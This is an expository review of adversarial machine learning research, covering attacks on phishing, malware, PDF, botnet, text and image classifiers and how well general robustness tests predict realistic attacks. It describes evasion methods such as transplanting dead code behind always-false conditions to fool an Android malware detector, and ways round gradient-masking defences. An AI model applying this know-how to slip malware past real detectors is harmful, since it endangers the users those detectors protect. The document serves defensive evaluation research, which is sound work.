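In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of how people attack classifiers in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check.

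The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages from this part of the study.

These data show that simple methods still cause trouble for a modern detector, but they are weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The company's sample contains only pages near the boundary between the two classes. An attacker who had computed a good evasion would aim for a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, and that page would never reach the experts. An incident database has the same limitation, because it lists only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real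 attackers compute gradients.

More recent work on intrusion detectors also relies mainly on argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider cannot read a deployed detector's gradients, that nobody designs such detectors to answer outsiders' queries, and that their features constrain one another. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require no knowledge of the detector and no queries to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier studies of practicality ignored how modern detectors change over time. An attack computed against one version of a detector may fail against a later one.

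However, a weakness can matter even if attackers don't use gradients to find it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one at each step. This attacker needs more luck or more attempts than one who follows the gradient, but both look for the same kind of file. An assessor can therefore use gradients simply to find the worst permitted change efficiently. The assessor needs to learn from the field which changes real attackers can make and how much effort or money those changes take.

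Apruzzese and colleagues also object to testing a classifier in isolation. Facebook's system for detecting spam has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system's response draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer learns little from it. The spammer has to get past every layer to succeed, and testing the bottom one alone would give little indication of how difficult that is.

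Malware researchers have met the same problem. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) recounts an automated attack that evaded two research classifiers 74.4 and 97.7 per cent of the time, but commercial antivirus products only 48.3 per cent of the time. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers together with drift detectors, programs that watch for changes in the data as malware evolves. They found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the drift detector, which an assessor who tests only the classifier would miss.

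Apruzzese and colleagues also find the cost of attacks missing from research. They reviewed 1,549 papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 88 of these concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' own labour. Papers on attacks usually measured the attacker's effort in queries, as Lowd and Meek had done in their theorems.

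A count of queries leaves out the attacker's working time, as a 2021 contest illustrates. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays for working time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

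The need for expertise limits an attack only until one skilled person automates it, though, because many unskilled people can then buy the tool. Researchers have built such a tool for Android malware.

### From feature values to working programs

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attacker has to do to produce a real object, such as a program, rather than a list of feature values. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the preceding six years, only about 40 had dealt with malware, and many of those did not go beyond feature values. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) calls attacks on feature values impractical, because the attacker would have to interfere with the classifier as it runs.

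Let φ be the procedure that turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker may be able to calculate a change δ such that the classifier would accept x + δ. But the attacker can only submit objects, and in general there is no way to invert φ. If the objects are programs, many may share the same features, and for some combinations of features no working program exists. Images are easier to attack because the attacker can change any pixel independently, and the gradient with respect to the pixels shows which changes help.

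Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should state:

- Available transformations: the changes that the attacker can make automatically, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what has to go on working, such as the malicious function of a program. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the attacker defines a set of tests that both versions must pass.
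- Plausibility: the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is often hard to check automatically.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

The attacker then looks for a sequence of available transformations, T, that makes φ(T(z)) look as harmless as possible to the classifier while T(z) meets the other three constraints.

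The resulting features are seldom exactly x + δ. To add one function call to a program, for example, the attacker may also have to add the objects that the call needs and the library that defines it, and each addition may change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η. The classifier therefore receives x + δ + η. The attacker did not choose η to influence the score, and it may help or hurt the attack.

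Their Android attack shows how an attacker can meet all the constraints at once. It targets DREBIN, a malware classifier that adds up weights for features such as permissions and web addresses, much as a linear spam filter does for words. The attack program takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into a malicious one. It puts each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and doesn't affect the malicious function. The conditions are designed to be hard for a code-analysis program to recognise as always false, so that it doesn't delete the new code as useless.

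Because the pieces come from real apps, they look genuine. The attack program rejects any piece that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous. To estimate the side effects, Pierazzi and colleagues first inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and discarded pieces that made an app look more malicious overall. Once the pieces are collected, altering an app typically takes less than two minutes.

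Earlier attacks had each failed to meet some constraint. One added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. This leaves the app working, but a defender can easily undo it by checking for permissions that the app never uses. Another attack transplanted code but broke most of the apps it altered.

### One classifier in two applications

A small example shows how much the constraints can matter. A linear classifier uses four features, a, b, c and d, with weights 2.0, 1.5, −0.3 and −2.5. It adds the weights of the features present to a constant of −0.5 and labels the input malicious if the score is at least zero. The attacker's input contains only a and b, so its score is 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

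Suppose the features are words and the attacker can insert or disguise any of them. The best single change is to insert d, which lowers the score to 0.5. If the attacker also disguises a, the score falls to −1.5 and the message passes.

Now suppose the features describe a program that needs both a and b to cause harm. The attacker can still add c and d, which lowers the score to 3.0 − 0.3 − 2.5 = 0.2. That is the lowest score the attacker can reach, so the classifier blocks the program no matter how many changes the attacker makes.

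Side effects can also decide the outcome. If the attacker finds a way to do without b, they can remove it and add c and d, for a score of −1.3. But if the code that contains d works only when b is present, adding d brings b back, and the lowest possible score is again 0.2.

| What the attacker can do | Features of the best version | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, b | 3.0 | Blocked |
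| Make any one change | a, b, d | 0.5 | Blocked |
| Make any two changes | b, d | −1.5 | Passes |
| Add anything, remove nothing | a, b, c, d | 0.2 | Blocked |
| Add anything, remove b | a, c, d | −1.3 | Passes |
| Add anything, remove b, but d requires b | a, b, c, d | 0.2 | Blocked |

The same classifier is therefore secure against this attack in one application and insecure in the other. A test that allowed two arbitrary changes would rate it insecure in both. The favourable result for the program also depends on details that can change. If retraining moved the weight of d from −2.5 to −2.8, the lowest score would be −0.1 and the program would pass.

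Pierazzi and colleagues prove two general results about such cases. The first is that an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists under constraints that reflect what is possible for real objects. In the example, no combination of features that includes both a and b scores below zero, so the attacker has no reason to try to write a program with such a score. The second is that an attack on a real object certainly exists if there is an attack on its features and the attacker knows, for every permitted change of features, a valid transformation that produces exactly that change. Image attackers come close to meeting this second condition because they can set each pixel separately. Malware authors usually don't, and have to search for a transformation whose side effects do not spoil the attack.

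### When a change alters the correct answer

An assessor also has to know the correct label of the altered input. In the message example, disguising a and inserting d got the message past the filter. If a was the product's name and readers can no longer recognise it, the message may no longer work as an advertisement. Likewise, if an attacker removes the harmful part of a program, the detector should let the program through.

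Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker with a given budget can make the classifier fail on a random input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that published definitions disagree about what counts as failing. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer on an input x, c(x) the correct answer, and x′ the altered input. An assessor can count an attack as successful in any of these cases:

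- h(x′) differs from h(x): the classifier changes its answer.
- h(x′) differs from c(x): the answer no longer matches the original input's correct label.
- h(x′) differs from c(x′): the answer is wrong for the altered input.

A certificate from randomized smoothing rules out only a change in the classifier's answer, h(x′) ≠ h(x). Robust accuracy on RobustBench compares h(x′) with the original label, c(x). The 2018 paper recommends comparing it with c(x′) by default, and calls this the error-region definition. The three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original input correctly and no permitted change can alter the correct label. Otherwise, they can disagree. If a detector blocks a harmful program but accepts it after somebody removes the harmful part, the detector has failed under the first two definitions but not under the third.

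The opposite error is more serious for proofs. Suppose that adding a stroke of twenty pixels turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. A classifier with a certificate against any change of twenty pixels must still answer "1", which is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that this happens to real classifiers. It presented small changes to inputs that led people to label them differently but provably did not affect the outputs of leading certified classifiers. It also found that defences against ordinary small-change attacks reduce accuracy on such inputs. A designer who only increases the size of the ball can therefore replace one weakness with another.

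Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to the data. Standard datasets contain features that predict the label well and that small changes barely affect. A classifier can score highly by relying on these features, but it may then miss small changes that alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found a related problem in pictures that AutoAttack had altered.

An assessor who chooses the error-region definition still has to determine c(x′). For a picture, the assessor can show it to people. For malware, somebody may have to run the program in a protected environment and see what it does. For spam, the answer may depend on the recipient, since one person may want a newsletter that another considers unwanted advertising.

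### How far a general procedure can take this in

Defenders of the general procedure can reasonably reply that the four constraints, the attacker's costs and the correct labels belong in the designer's description of the attacker. The procedure of Biggio and colleagues already allows for application-specific limits on what the attacker can change. Researchers who start from the application have also produced general schemes. Pierazzi and colleagues used one set of headings to describe attacks on image and audio classifiers, face recognition, text, PDF files, and Windows and Android programs. Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to state the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, as the general procedure requires, but for the whole system.

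The reply seems right that the procedure could in principle accommodate every description of an attacker that the cases above require. It is less convincing about the work involved, because the difficult part of each case was finding out what to enter. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, could not have learned from a general rule that an attacker can hide code behind a condition that is always false. They had to understand Android programs and the tools that analyse them.

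The procedure also needs changes before it can handle a whole system. An assessor could treat all of Facebook's layers as a single classifier and measure what gets through, but the sampling algorithm works with a fixed dataset and gives each attack sample the label of its original class. The algorithm would need access to the running system, including its delays and any human reviewers, and someone would have to check that the labels are still correct after the inputs are altered.

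A designer can't learn from even a complete test of the classifier whether it was worth attacking. Such a test assumes that the attacker will choose the best available change to the data, but an equally rational attacker might simply knock over a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues regard an easier attack that needs no labelling error as a sign that a study of adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system. The defence may then lie outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant could alert its owner whenever it receives a command, so that the owner would notice a hidden command in a television advertisement.

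Some results carry over between applications without such detailed knowledge. If a classifier withstands every change on a long list, it also withstands an attacker who can make only some of those changes. An assessor who is unsure which changes malware authors can make may therefore allow too many. A classifier that passes will be secure in any application with tighter limits on the attacker, as long as the inputs and correct labels are the same. A failure does not carry over, as the four-feature classifier shows. Since few classifiers withstand an attacker who is allowed so many changes, this method will rarely determine whether a classifier is secure in a particular application.

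Gilmer and colleagues themselves would like something between a single norm-ball test and a separate study of every product. They suggest that researchers collect families of changes that preserve an image's content, train classifiers on some families and test them on the others. Such a test could serve both the copyright filter and a filter that blocks abusive images, because both face attackers who must preserve content. It would show how well a classifier handles changes its designer did not foresee, although an intelligent attacker would probably do more damage than random changes. For spam, malware and other attacks with fewer restrictions, Gilmer and colleagues expect the details to differ so much that researchers should first solve particular problems and generalise later.

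## Whether results on general tests carry over to realistic attacks

Realistic attacks are slow to run as well as hard to design. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), altering a Windows malware program without breaking it took about 45 seconds. Changing only a program's feature values, by projected gradient descent (PGD), took 0.002 seconds. A designer would save a great deal of work if results for the fast attack predicted results for the slow one.

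Defenders of general tests expect the results to carry over to realistic attacks, at least roughly. They think a classifier that does well on the norm-ball problem should do better against real attackers than one that does badly, even if real attackers change inputs in other ways. Critics expect no reliable relation between test results and performance against real attackers, because the limits in a general test aren't based on what attackers can do or want.

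Defenders and critics of general tests disagree about two predictions. The first is that training a classifier against an unrealistic attack also makes it more accurate under a realistic one, ideally by as much as training against the realistic attack would. The second is that the classifier that performs better on the general test also performs better under realistic attack. Defenders need both predictions to hold in most applications. Critics would be right if the gains in accuracy were negligible and the general test ranked classifiers in the same order as realistic attacks no more often than chance.

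Training against PGD might make every classifier more resistant to realistic attacks, even if the one that ranks first against PGD does not rank first against those attacks. Most of the direct experiments test whether protection carries over, but someone choosing between finished classifiers needs to know whether rankings do.

### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose three applications with a published, working realistic attack. In each, they trained one copy of a classifier on samples from an unrealistic attack and another on the same number of samples from the realistic attack. They then ran the realistic attack on both. The table shows the share of attack samples that each classifier labelled correctly.

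| Application | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Text: news topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
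| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The realistic text attack, TextFooler, swaps in synonyms for the words that most affect the classifier's output, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes single letters and turns "poorly" into "pKorly". Against TextFooler, training on misspellings produced only 12 to 31 per cent of the improvement that training on synonyms did. But this test favours training on synonyms, because TextFooler also generated the synonym training samples. Against PWWS, a different synonym attack that neither classifier had trained on, misspellings produced 36 to 56 per cent of the improvement.

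Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the partial success by comparing how the two attacks move a sentence within the classifier's internal representation. The cosine similarity between the two movements, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, was 0.89 for the film reviews and 0.92 for the tweets. However, the synonym samples were more spread out, so training on misspellings left some regions uncovered. Training for 20 rounds instead of five did not help.

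It is debatable whether misspellings are unrealistic, since spammers have long used them to disguise words. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that automatic spelling correction removed 87.4 per cent of the successful DeepWordBug samples and only 7.31 per cent of TextFooler's, but a filter that does not correct spelling has to deal with both attacks.

The botnet detectors look for traffic from hijacked computers, using features that constrain one another. For example, the total bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together, while every PGD sample broke some constraint. Training on the PGD samples nevertheless protected the detectors against FENCE completely according to the results table, or 99.70 per cent according to the discussion. Both attacks mainly changed the number of bytes sent from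 port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses, so a detector that has learned not to rely on that feature is protected against either attack.

The perfect scores call for some caution because they cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100 per cent. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report the area under the curve, which covers ordinary traffic too, but it does not depend on the detector's threshold and so cannot rule out that the detector flagged everything. For Rbot the area was only 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

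In the malware experiment, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files and runs them in a protected environment to check that they still work. Training on PGD samples raised the detector's accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. MoEvA2, another attack that takes little computation, obeyed every constraint that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but training on its samples slightly reduced accuracy, to 75.75 per cent. Using four times as many samples made no difference. An attack can satisfy all the listed constraints and still miss most of what a real attacker would do. MoEvA2 changed only features that record how often each byte occurs, whereas AIMED also changed many that record which system functions a program uses.

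The attacks also differed in strength. On average, the attacks that took little compute moved a program about 2 per cent of the distance to the nearest harmless program in feature space, and AIMED moved it 42 times that distance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the problem with the unrealistic samples was that they contained the wrong changes or that the changes were too small. Giving PGD a larger budget did not settle this, because its changes stopped growing.

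### PDF malware and the features an attacker must keep

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, compared the two kinds of training on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, keeps the most promising versions, and checks in a protected environment that they remain harmful. Their general attack changes feature values directly and looks for the vector x that minimises

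f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f(x) is the detector's score for maliciousness, x₀ is the original file's features, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. This is a softer limit than a norm ball, but it too takes no account of what a PDF file needs in order to work.

They trained each detector in rounds, each time attacking it, adding the samples that evaded it to the training data, and retraining it. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML then failed to get past the detector.

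| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained on feature changes | Trained on feature changes, some features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

General training worked as well as realistic training for PDFRate, whose features describe a file's content and details such as its size and author. It fell well short for SL2013 and Hidost, whose features record which paths connect objects in the file's structure. Whether protection carries over can therefore depend on the features, even when the application and the attacker stay the same.

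Tong and colleagues trace the shortfall to conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. If a file attacks its reader through a script that runs when the file is opened, it must keep the path to that script. A feature-space attacker can delete the path with a small change to the feature values. Training on such samples presumably fits the detector to malicious files that lack the path, although no such file would work.

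Tong and colleagues identified eight of SL2013's 6,087 features as conserved. Forbidding the simulated attacker to change these eight raised the detector's resistance to EvadeML from 62 to 87 per cent. The designer therefore needs some knowledge of the application, but perhaps not much. The conserved features are hard to find from statistics alone, since many are also common in harmless files. When Tong and colleagues selected eight features with a standard statistical method, only three were conserved.

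The result most favourable to general tests came from trials of five other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add harmless-looking features, always evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. The detectors trained on feature changes with the conserved features fixed blocked it every time. Another attack wrote the names of crucial PDF entries in a numerical code that the PDFRate software failed to recognise. The EvadeML-trained detector with numerical features blocked only 30 per cent of these files, while the detector trained on unrestricted feature changes blocked all of them.

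Training against one realistic attack may therefore give narrower protection than training against a general attack. This also casts some doubt on the malware result above, because Dyrmishi and colleagues trained and tested their best detector on the same attack, AIMED, and the 95.24 per cent might not hold against a different one.

MalGAN is an easy case for the general approach, though. Tong and colleagues did not use it to build actual PDF files, and the feature-space attacker used in training could already make every change that MalGAN makes. A more demanding attack hid malicious scripts inside harmless files, at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. Training on changes to the recorded features cannot prepare a detector for changes outside those features. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to protect.

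### Attacks that the designer did not foresee

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change that the designer trained against and others as well. Real attackers often cannot make some of the changes inside the norm ball used in general tests, but can make many outside it. Results on general tests and results against realistic attacks therefore don't guarantee each other, and only experiments can show how often they agree.

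Image researchers have run many such experiments, though mostly with artificial attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers on photographs in 100 classes, each against one of eight attacks. The attacks included the usual L∞ and L2 changes, warping the picture, and adding fog and snow placed to do the most damage.

An accuracy of 40 per cent may be good against one attack and poor against another, so they scaled each score by what a specialist can achieve. For an attack A, they measured a classifier's accuracy at six strengths and calculated

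UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by classifiers trained on A).

If a classifier's accuracies add up to 180 and the specialists' to 360, its UAR (unforeseen attack robustness) is 50. The mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks other than L∞ and L2. The table shows results for increasing L∞ training budgets, measured in brightness steps out of 255.

| Training budget | Accuracy without attack (%) | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
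|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the training budget rises to 4, the classifier gets better at resisting both the attack it trained on and the others. Beyond 4, it keeps improving against the attack it trained on but gets worse against the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L∞ training fits a classifier to L∞ changes and makes its resistance less general.

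The paper also reports results for six classifiers trained against L2 changes, bringing the total to 13 classifiers and 78 pairs. The L∞ score and the mUAR rank 59 of these pairs in the same order, compared with 39 expected by chance. But among the five classifiers with the highest L∞ scores, the two measures rank nine of the ten pairs in opposite orders. The L∞ test is good at distinguishing defended classifiers from undefended ones, but in this sample it was worse than chance at choosing between the best classifiers, which is what people mainly use a leaderboard for.

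In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the mUAR with a simpler score, UA2, the plain average of a classifier's accuracy against eight attacks that it did not train on. To check that the altered pictures were still recognisable, they had human raters label them, and the raters were correct on 91.2 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent of the originals. Kaufmann and colleagues describe robustness to norm-ball changes as correlated with UA2 but distinct from it across their ImageNet classifiers.

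Two of the paper's classifiers are both ResNet-50s but were trained differently. The one trained against L∞ changes is more accurate on the L∞ test, at 38.9 per cent against 34.1, but the one trained against L2 changes has the higher average accuracy across the listed attacks (UA2), at 13.9 per cent against 10.0. The paper recommends L2 training as the stronger baseline. Its advantage in UA2 depends on a single attack, which alters pictures in the compressed JPEG format. Under that attack, the L2-trained classifier is 39.7 per cent accurate and the L∞-trained one 6.9 per cent. Without it, the averages are 10.2 per cent for L2 training and 10.4 for L∞ training. The ranking of two classifiers can therefore depend on whether one attack is included, and someone has to judge whether real attackers would use it.

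DINOv2, a large image model that had no training against attacks, has the highest UA2, 27.7, even though AutoAttack reduces its accuracy against small L∞ changes to zero. This is not strong evidence that a classifier can fail the general test and still resist other attacks, because a stronger search might reduce the 27.7 as well. Ordinary PGD left DINOv2 with an L∞ accuracy of 15.3 per cent rather than zero, and the eight other attacks also search with PGD.

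### Resistance to several distances at once

If a single distance is too narrow, a designer can train against several. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a UA2 of 51.1, compared with 39.8 for one trained only on L∞ changes.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against 180 attacks, nine types at 20 strengths each. The types include changes limited by three measures of distance, shifts in colour and small movements of pixels. Like Kang and colleagues, they scaled each classifier's accuracy on an attack by that of a specialist, here a small network trained on exactly that attack. They then ranked the classifiers by their average score over all 180 attacks and, separately, by their lowest score.

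A classifier trained against three distances with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A classifier trained against L2 changes alone, with a million synthetic pictures, came second with 65.44, ahead of a version of the first classifier trained without extra data, which scored 63.54. On average, then, training on one narrow problem carried over quite well to attacks outside it.

The lowest scores give the opposite impression. The best three were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so every classifier did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The classifiers with these three scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average. Their order by lowest score hardly matters when the scores are this low, and none of them should be called secure against an attacker who can choose among the 180 attacks.

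Dai and colleagues also found that some lessons from single-distance research did not carry over. Larger networks usually resist norm-ball changes better, but in these experiments smaller ones generally scored higher across the full set of attacks. Longer training raised the average score across attacks but lowered the minimum. The average is informative if attackers use a mixture of methods out of habit, while the minimum is the better guide if they look for the method that works. An assessor therefore has to know how attackers behave to choose between the two measures.

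### Newer results on tabular data and malware

The image experiments mainly test how many kinds of change a classifier resists, because fog and pixel shifts are not much more realistic than norm-ball changes. Research on tabular data, such as loan applications or payment records, bears more directly on realism because the records must obey rules. A fraudster can change the amount of a payment but not last year's payments, and some fields must equal the sum of others.

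*TabularBench* (2024) compared robustness under attacks that respect such rules with robustness under attacks that ignore them. It found no relation between the two for neural networks with standard training, but a linear relation for three network designs when they were trained with adversarial training and artificially varied data. As Kang and colleagues' figures also suggest for images, the usefulness of the general test depends on which classifiers one compares. But here the general test did not predict robustness to rule-respecting attacks for undefended classifiers, where the image test had done best.

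*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows that an unconstrained test can make a classifier look either weaker or stronger than it is. One attack succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time when it could change anything but 42.9 per cent of the time when it had to produce valid records, so the unconstrained test made the classifier look too weak. But most of the unconstrained successes were invalid, and correcting for unrealistic samples cut the rate to 0.12 per cent, which makes the classifier look almost invulnerable. CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had an overall robustness score of 83 with unconstrained attacks and 65 with attacks designed for tabular data, so a bank that relied on the first score would be too confident.

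These results confirm the earlier finding that general tests can fail outside image recognition, and show that the problem affects measuring robustness as well as protecting against attacks. The question is still open, and *FraudBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring how conclusions about the robustness of financial risk models change with the test protocol.

Recent malware papers have mostly responded by building the application's limits into the defence. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) considers certificates against small changes unrealistic for malware, and develops detectors based on monotonicity. A monotonic detector's score cannot fall when a program gains features, so an attacker cannot lower it by adding any amount of harmless code. Earlier detectors of this kind were more resistant to attack but had significantly worse detection performance. *REPLICANT*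 (2026) trains an attack program to choose from a set of real code changes with known effects on the features. It still lists adversarial training among the few defences that have consistently worked in tests, which agrees with Tong and colleagues' results as long as the training samples resemble what attackers can produce.

The text and botnet findings date from 2022. The text classifier, DistilBERT, is very small by 2026 standards, and larger language models may handle both misspellings and synonyms better. The partial protection found in those experiments may not hold for them.

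### An experiment on rankings

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to rank the same classifiers by general tests and by realistic attacks in many applications. They should choose the applications before seeing any results, because it is easy to find one that supports either side. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied three applications and found full protection in one, partial protection in another and none in the third.

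In each application, the researchers might train 20 classifiers by the same set of methods, with different distances and budgets. They would run the general tests with fixed settings. People who know the application would then attack each classifier with several realistic methods, none used in training, and check that the altered emails, programs or records still work. The researchers could rank the classifiers by their results on the general tests and again by their results against the realistic attacks. They could then count how many of the 190 pairs of classifiers are in the same order in both rankings, and do a separate count for the top five.

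Researchers would also need to know how often ranking classifiers by ordinary accuracy predicts which ones better withstand realistic attacks. If accuracy predicts this as well as the general test does, the general test adds nothing. Pairs of classifiers within one application are not independent evidence about other applications, so the sample size for the main question is the number of applications, and a dozen would be a modest start. The computing time would be tolerable. At 45 seconds a file, attacking 20 malware detectors with 1,000 files each would take one machine about ten and a half days. Writing a realistic attack for every application would take much longer.

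Defenders of general tests would be right if the two rankings agreed in nearly all the applications, including among the best classifiers. If they agreed no more than by chance, or if a ranking by ordinary accuracy matched the realistic one at least as well, the critics would be right. Judging by the experiments so far, the rankings will probably agree in some applications and not in others. The researchers should therefore also record how far the general and realistic attacks change the same features, in the same direction and by similar amounts. If that overlap predicted agreement, a designer could measure it on a few dozen realistic samples before deciding whether to rely on the easier general test.

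## Whether testing can establish security

An experiment that ranks classifiers by their resistance to attack can be no better than the attacks it uses. A successful attack proves that the classifier has a weakness, but an attack may fail because the classifier is secure or because the attack is poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this an asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018): an attacker need only demonstrate one way past a defence, whereas the designer has to show that there is none.

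Testing can put a statistical upper limit on how often a particular attack succeeds. Suppose an attack is run on 300 independently chosen inputs and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the attack succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time. For n failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/n. Wittel and Wu's 1,000 failures against the CRM114 filter put the limit at 0.3 per cent, but only for the one advertisement they tested, padded with random words.

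Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 tries. More importantly, the limit applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Repeating that attack cannot rule out a better one that might succeed every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can work out which input causes one can trigger it on the first try.

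Kloft and Laskov concluded from similar reasoning that experiments cannot establish security at all. Whether that is too strict depends partly on how often attacks have failed only because they were weak.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The designers had claimed that these defences withstood white-box attackers who make small changes to images, but had offered no proofs. Athalye and colleagues got past six of them completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

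All seven relied on gradient masking. PGD depends on the gradient of the loss, and a defence can make that gradient useless without removing the harmful inputs. Suppose a designer rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the picture reaches the classifier. Raising a value from 101 to 102 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising it to 106 changes what the classifier receives from 100 to 110, and enough such changes can still produce a wrong label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, use it to alter the picture, and try the result on the complete system.

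Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. They ran the defence normally to get its output, but replaced the part that interfered with the gradient with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. One of their targets, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured a robust accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. This happened because the classifier had trained against an attack that was too weak.

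Other defences used randomness to make the gradient unreliable. One resized each picture by a random amount and added a border of random width before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was of little use for the next. The designers had tested an attack that worked on a few choices at once and considered a broader one "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero. PixelDefend, another of the nine, cleans a picture through a calculation so long that the gradient can shrink to almost nothing when it is traced back through the steps. Its accuracy fell from 46 to 9 per cent.

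The results in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding contained a sign that something was wrong with its white-box attack. That attack left the defended classifier's accuracy at 80 per cent, while a black-box attack, which used pictures made to fool a different classifier and none of the defended one's gradients, reduced it to 67 per cent. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a sound white-box attack should never do worse.

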